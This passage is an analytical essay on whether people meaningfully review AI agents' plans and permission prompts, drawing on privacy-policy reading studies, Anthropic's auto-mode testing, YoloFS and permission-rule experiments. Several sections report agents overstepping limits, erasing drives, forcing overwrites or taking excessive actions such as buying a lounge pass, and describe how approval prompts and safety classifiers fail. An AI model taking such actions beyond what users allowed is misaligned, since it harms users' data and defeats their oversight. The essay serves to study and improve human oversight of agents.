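| Key terms highlighted | 47 | 19% | 8 s | 121 s | – | – |
| Highlighting and short explanations | 48 | 21% | 39 s | 117 s | 7 of 38 | 109 s |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 48 | 42% | 70 s | 152 s | 6 of 28 | 66 s |
| Highlighting on six timed pages | 49 | 31% | 55 s | 162 s | – | – |
| Highlighting and explanations on six timed pages | 55 | 15% | 51 s | 138 s | 16 of 47 | 143 s |

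Each timed slide or page stayed on the screen for at least five seconds.

The slides had the highest pass rate and added only about half a minute to the whole process compared with plain text. But after Ma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the only reliable difference was between the slides and the timed pages with explanations. Slides may therefore beat plain text, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Highlighting alone made almost no difference, which isn't surprising given that half of the parents left the page within eight seconds. The explanations didn't clearly help either. On timed pages, the pass rate was lower with them than without, though this may be chance.

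The added friction also led more parents to call the time a burden. The share was 17% with plain text, 19% with highlighting, 24% with highlighted timed pages and 31% with slides. It was 41% and 44% in the two versions with explanations, both of which made most parents take the quiz twice.

The second-try scores probably overstate how well parents understood the policy. Parents knew which answers had been wrong and got the same questions again, so they could improve by choosing a different answer. In the version with highlighting and explanations on one page, half of those who retook the quiz spent less than nine seconds on the policy the second time, yet 63% of them raised their score.

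The question with the fewest correct answers was about how the parents and the company would settle disputes, a topic people may not expect in a privacy policy. Only 32% answered it correctly at first, and more than two thirds of those who missed it and retook the quiz missed it again. That would fit Ayres and Schwartz's concern about unexpected terms, but the question may simply have been harder than the rest.

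In the three versions where parents could consent regardless of their score, 107 of the 110 who failed the quiz consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. (Both counts follow from the published percentages.) Clicking to consent therefore did not indicate whether a parent had understood the policy. Understanding it also made no visible difference to the decision, perhaps because the policy was fairly ordinary and the parents knew they were in a study.

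### Better layouts, similar understanding

Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, tracked the eye movements of 48 people, mainly students, as they read a 2,000-word privacy policy. Some scrolled through plain text. Others saw expandable sections, collapsed to show either only their titles or a one-sentence preview of each.

The layout changed how people read. They skipped and jumped around most with titles alone, and skipped fewer sections with previews. But Xiao and colleagues found no reliable difference in how well people answered questions about the policy, with an average of 63% correct. With only 15 to 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Across all layouts, people who looked at the text longer tended to answer more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.33).

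People judged their own reading poorly. They rated their carefulness at about 5 out of 10 each time, although their eye movements differed considerably between layouts. They were most satisfied with the collapsed sections without previews, which they had read in the most fragmented way.

A larger experiment also found that format affected people's experience more than their understanding. In *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026), 454 people in the UK read the privacy policy of either OpenAI or TikTok. One group saw ordinary text, and another saw a version in which animations explained the policy step by step as the reader scrolled. The rest saw an interactive chart or one of two tables modelled on food labels.

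Compared with ordinary text, the scroll-driven version scored 0.65 points higher for engagement and 0.50 higher for clarity on five-point scales, and 0.63 lower for mental load. But on true-or-false questions, where guessing would get half right, the estimated share of correct answers was between 73% and 78% in every format. Only a table did reliably better than the scroll-driven version, by 2.5 percentage points. Whether people were given TikTok's policy or OpenAI's made much more difference than the format.

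Everyone in this study had to spend at least 90 seconds on the policy before moving on, nine times as long as the median parent spent on plain text in Ma's experiment. The study therefore can't show whether animations would get anyone to read a policy they would otherwise skip.

### How far a plan resembles a licence

The rate of one or two readers in 1,000 is a poor guide to how many people read plans, because a licence is rarely worth reading. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that some term will later cost a buyer $500. Even if the buyer was certain to spot the term and could avoid it for free, ten minutes of reading would save only 50 cents on average. In practice, the buyer can avoid the term only by giving up the program, and a competitor's licence may contain the same term. Reading stage 4 of the database plan also takes ten minutes, but it is worth $600 under the invented figures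 used earlier. A sensible person could therefore skip every licence and still read that plan. Figures on how often people approve real agents' requests are more direct evidence.

Being able to change a plan should also encourage people to read it. The Behavioural Insights Team cites research by Becher and Unger-Aviram suggesting that people are more likely to read a contract if they think they can influence its terms. People will also open a long document when they need something from it. Participants in Méndez and Such's study, unlike shoppers, had questions to answer, and 86 of the 96 who were given a table with a link to the full policy opened it.

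But an unread plan can be more dangerous than an unread contract, because consumers who don't read contracts have other protection. Courts can refuse to enforce an outrageous term, such as one requiring users to give a social network their child, and sellers have reputations to protect. The database plan exists for one company, so no other customer will read it first, and no court can bring back deleted accounts. The agent's developer may hear about mistakes that many customers report, but probably not about an unusual combination of two actions in one plan.

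The agent usually works for the reviewer, while a seller's lawyers work for the seller, so an unread plan is less likely than an unread contract to contain something deliberately unfavourable. But this may also make people less inclined to read the plan, just as shoppers were less likely to open the licences of large companies.

Seeing the immediate effects of plans they approved should teach reviewers to read more carefully. But when a harm stays hidden, such as the loss of the archived accounts, approving a plan is much like accepting a licence.

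The findings most likely to carry over from contracts to plans are those that don't depend on why people didn't read. Neither a record of clicks nor reviewers' own statements that they read carefully can prove that anyone understood a plan. A more pleasant display may also leave people no better informed, which fits the results for Magentic-UI's combined display.

Ayres and Schwartz's warning box is harder to adapt. A seller can survey thousands of customers about the same contract, which isn't possible for a plan made for one company and one occasion. The company could instead ask the reviewer to write down a few expectations before seeing the plan. If a manager wrote "all customer records will be in the new database," the agent or separate software could compare that with action 23, which copies only the active accounts.

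A quiz could work for plans if the company, not the agent, chooses the questions. The company could ask the same question about every database move, such as "Where will a former customer's records be when this is finished?" Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, because finding it requires the reviewer to look at both the copying and the deletion. The parents in Ma's experiment usually needed one or two minutes for their quiz. This question would probably take longer, but still much less than the 50 minutes needed to read all 100 actions. Guessing would be much less likely to work if the reviewer also had to name the lines of the plan that support the answer.

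## One plan or many small approvals

A quiz is practical before one large approval but not before each of 100 small ones. The unit of approval, meaning what one "yes" authorizes, affects both how much of a plan the reviewer sees at a time and how often they have to decide. The database plan could be approved in any of these units.

| Unit of approval | Number of decisions | What the reviewer sees each time |
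|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | 1, before there is a plan | A type of action, such as "delete old snapshots" |
| Whole plan | 1 | 5, 25 or 100 lines |
| Stage | 5 | 1, 5 or 20 lines |
| Single action | 100 | 1 line |

A reviewer who approves every action separately sees all 100 actions in full, but only one at a time. Action 23, which leaves out the archived accounts, comes up 72 prompts before action 95, which deletes the snapshots. Approving each action just before it runs does let the reviewer check the results so far and refuse an action that was never in the plan.

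Most commercial agents use several units of approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while running, 14 let users write rules in advance, and 16 let users set boundaries such as which folders the agent may touch. Wang and colleagues rate approval during the run as strong protection that takes a lot of mental effort, because every sensitive action waits for a person's consent, but the protection is strong only if the person reads the request.

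### 97% of prompts, 61% of plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission to run individual commands or present a plan for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

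One plan can cover many actions, so a higher rejection rate for plans than for prompts doesn't necessarily mean that people review plans far more carefully. Suppose a user rejects 3% of prompts, each independently of the others. In a task with 16 prompts, the chance that this user rejects at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. The user would then object to the same share of tasks whether reviewing prompts or a plan. Real refusals probably cluster, and Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts a typical plan replaces, so this example shows only that the number of actions a plan covers could explain the gap.

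A user may also reject a plan that contains no mistake because they remembered another requirement, changed their mind, or preferred a different approach that was no safer. Partly for this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if only 3% deserved refusal. Testing whether people read the prompts requires including one that they clearly ought to refuse.

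### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI system checks an agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

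| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 143 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. These counts are calculated from the published totals.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, where people respond less to something as they see it more often, although clinicians' responses to repeated alerts suggest that a prompt's content matters too. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so habituation can explain only a small part of the failure. In the database plan, the deletion would be the 95th prompt, and it looks much less alarming than a command chosen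 for being dangerous.

Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had little to lose from a wrong approval because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command, and testers who had passed 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how an engineer guarding the company's only copy of its records would do. The study does show that displaying a dangerous command in full and waiting for a click can fail most of the time.

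The 89% also needs some caution. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what its employees wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the shared history. As with an abstract line in a plan, the user may have had only the harmless refinements in mind. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and moving a company's customer records would surely count.

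### When one action hides many

A request to approve a single action can still be abstract. The command `python3 setup.py` is one action, but it runs whatever the file contains. A reviewer who approves it without opening the file knows about as little about what it will do as one who approves "Copy the records".

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found this problem among 290 public reports about coding agents and files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, such as an agent erasing a drive. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers counted user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a decision on each, often by switching the prompts off. In 31, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do to the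 files. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

When user review contributed to a problem, the user more often hadn't reviewed the work than had reviewed it and made a mistake. But people post about disasters and not about sessions that went well, so the reports can't show how often either failure happens. The causes also overlap. The AI model's behaviour contributed to the problem in 168 reports, and the software around it contributed in 218.

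Zhong and colleagues propose replacing most of the small approvals with one review at the end. Their system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. Before accepting them, the user sees which files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted, whatever commands it used. YoloFS still asks the user for approval before the agent reads something sensitive, because nobody can undo a leak.

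In a test of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and YoloFS held them for the user to accept or reject. These results don't show whether a tired user would reject them. For the database plan, a similar list of pending changes would show the deleted snapshot files while the company could still keep them. It would not include the archived accounts, because failing to copy them doesn't change any file, and YoloFS covers files on the user's machine, not a remote database.

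### Rules written before the plan exists

A standing rule can remove many approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much in practice. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but either way, nearly half or more of the users with rules had approved practically everything.

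Such a rule is more abstract than any line in the database plan. "Retire the old system" at least limits the agent to actions that serve that purpose, while "allow Python" covers any purpose. Users also write the rule without seeing what it will later permit. When someone switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules this broad because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the check.

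A rule can also forbid an action. One against deleting snapshots would rule out action 95 before the agent had written a plan. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people write such rules. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

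One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a language model had already allowed eight necessary actions and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The last group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Average result | Every action | Automated review | Own rules |
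|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time deciding, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules had the least protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in this group individually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two excessive actions without affecting any necessary one, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask".

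It's unclear why the rule writers approved more when asked, but writing rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan points out that the comparison is uneven, because this group saw prompts only for the types of action they had set to "ask". After correction for multiple comparisons, the overall difference between rules and automated review wasn't reliable, but the difference between rules and approving every action was. The latter difference also appeared before Yan recruited extra people for the rules group alone, although that group then had only 16 members.

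Approving every action worked much better here than in Anthropic's study. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would permit. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, and some of Yan's excessive actions were arguably helpful (most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight). Still, small approvals may work reasonably well when they are few and easy to understand.

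### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Surveys give a more flattering picture of how people handle prompts. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described approving an action and then watching the agent do something else.

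Most respondents (77%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they really do this, many would pause at action 95 but have no such reason to pause at action 23, so they could still miss the connection.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found little sign that those who carefully review an agent's code are also more careful with its requests for approval. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The types included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. This matters because an action may leave no trace in the code. A developer might check every line of the database agent's copying program, correctly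 find no faults, and still approve the deletion without close review.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and see more prompts. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review the agents' requests for approval less closely.

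More encouragingly, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of risky action. They may simply be more careful people. All these answers are also self-reported, and readers of privacy policies were poor judges of how careful they were.

### Plausible plans and missing actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to comparing review of a whole plan with review of each action. The 248 participants worked with an agent that wrote a plan with substeps and then carried it out one action at a time. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both and some neither. Everyone did the same six simulated tasks, three with a correct plan and three with a flawed one.

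Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and group, while 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones. Being able to edit didn't reliably help people judge which plans to trust. It also made the correct plans slightly worse on average, because people changed things that were already right.

The results for individual tasks are more useful than the averages. The figures are the share of participants whose task ended correctly.

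| Task | Neither | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan, wrong choice during the run) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Weekday alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges in one step. The agent performs one action per step, so it carried out one exchange and skipped the other. People who could correct only the actions never got both exchanges done, because they saw prompts only for actions the agent was about to take, and these never included the skipped exchange. People who could edit the plan had a chance to split the step, but few succeeded.

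In the Japan task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent made this mistake after people had reviewed the plan, so editing the plan couldn't fix it. Checking the actions helped somewhat. The two kinds of review therefore catch different errors, and neither caught most of them. Across all six tasks, the differences in correct results were not statistically significant.

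The agent used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and newer agents would probably make different mistakes. People may also be more careful with real money than with a simulated currency exchange. But even with a better agent, some errors would be visible only in the plan and others only during the run.

### Testing both units on one hazard

None of these studies compares plan-level and action-level review of the same hazard, though other studies may. He et al. used different errors in different tasks. Yan compared ways of approving actions, with no plan to review.

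*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is closer to the database hazard because it concerns actions that are each permitted but together do something forbidden. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions that an agent proposed, using one of four displays. Two of the displays contained the same facts, but one arranged the agent's earlier actions by time and the other linked them to their combined consequence. Comparing these two is a good way to separate the effect of organizing information from the effect of adding it. However, every participant decided action by action, so the study didn't test approval of a whole plan.

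A direct test would give everyone the same database plan and vary both the level of detail and the unit of approval:

| | One decision | Separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stages | The outline, approved once | Each stage, approved in turn |
| 100 actions | All the actions on one page, approved once | Each action, approved in turn |

Comparing the two cells in the bottom row would show the effect of splitting the approval, since the wording is the same in both. The two cells in the left column involve the same number of decisions, so comparing them would show the effect of detail. People who approve actions one at a time should see each action's result before the next prompt, as they would in practice. Otherwise, the test would remove the main advantage of deciding late.

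Half of the participants should get a sound plan, because otherwise a group that refuses everything would look perfect. A refusal of the flawed plan should count only if the person can explain that the archived accounts would disappear, which removes the uncertainty about what Anthropic's 39% means. The researchers should also record how long each person takes and repeat the test with a single harmful action, since people giving small approvals may catch one harmful action much more reliably than a harmful combination.

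Such a test is feasible. If 15% of people find the hazard under one arrangement and 30% under another, about 120 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing four arrangements, each with a sound and a flawed plan, would take about 960 people, slightly fewer than Anthropic recruited to test a single prompt.
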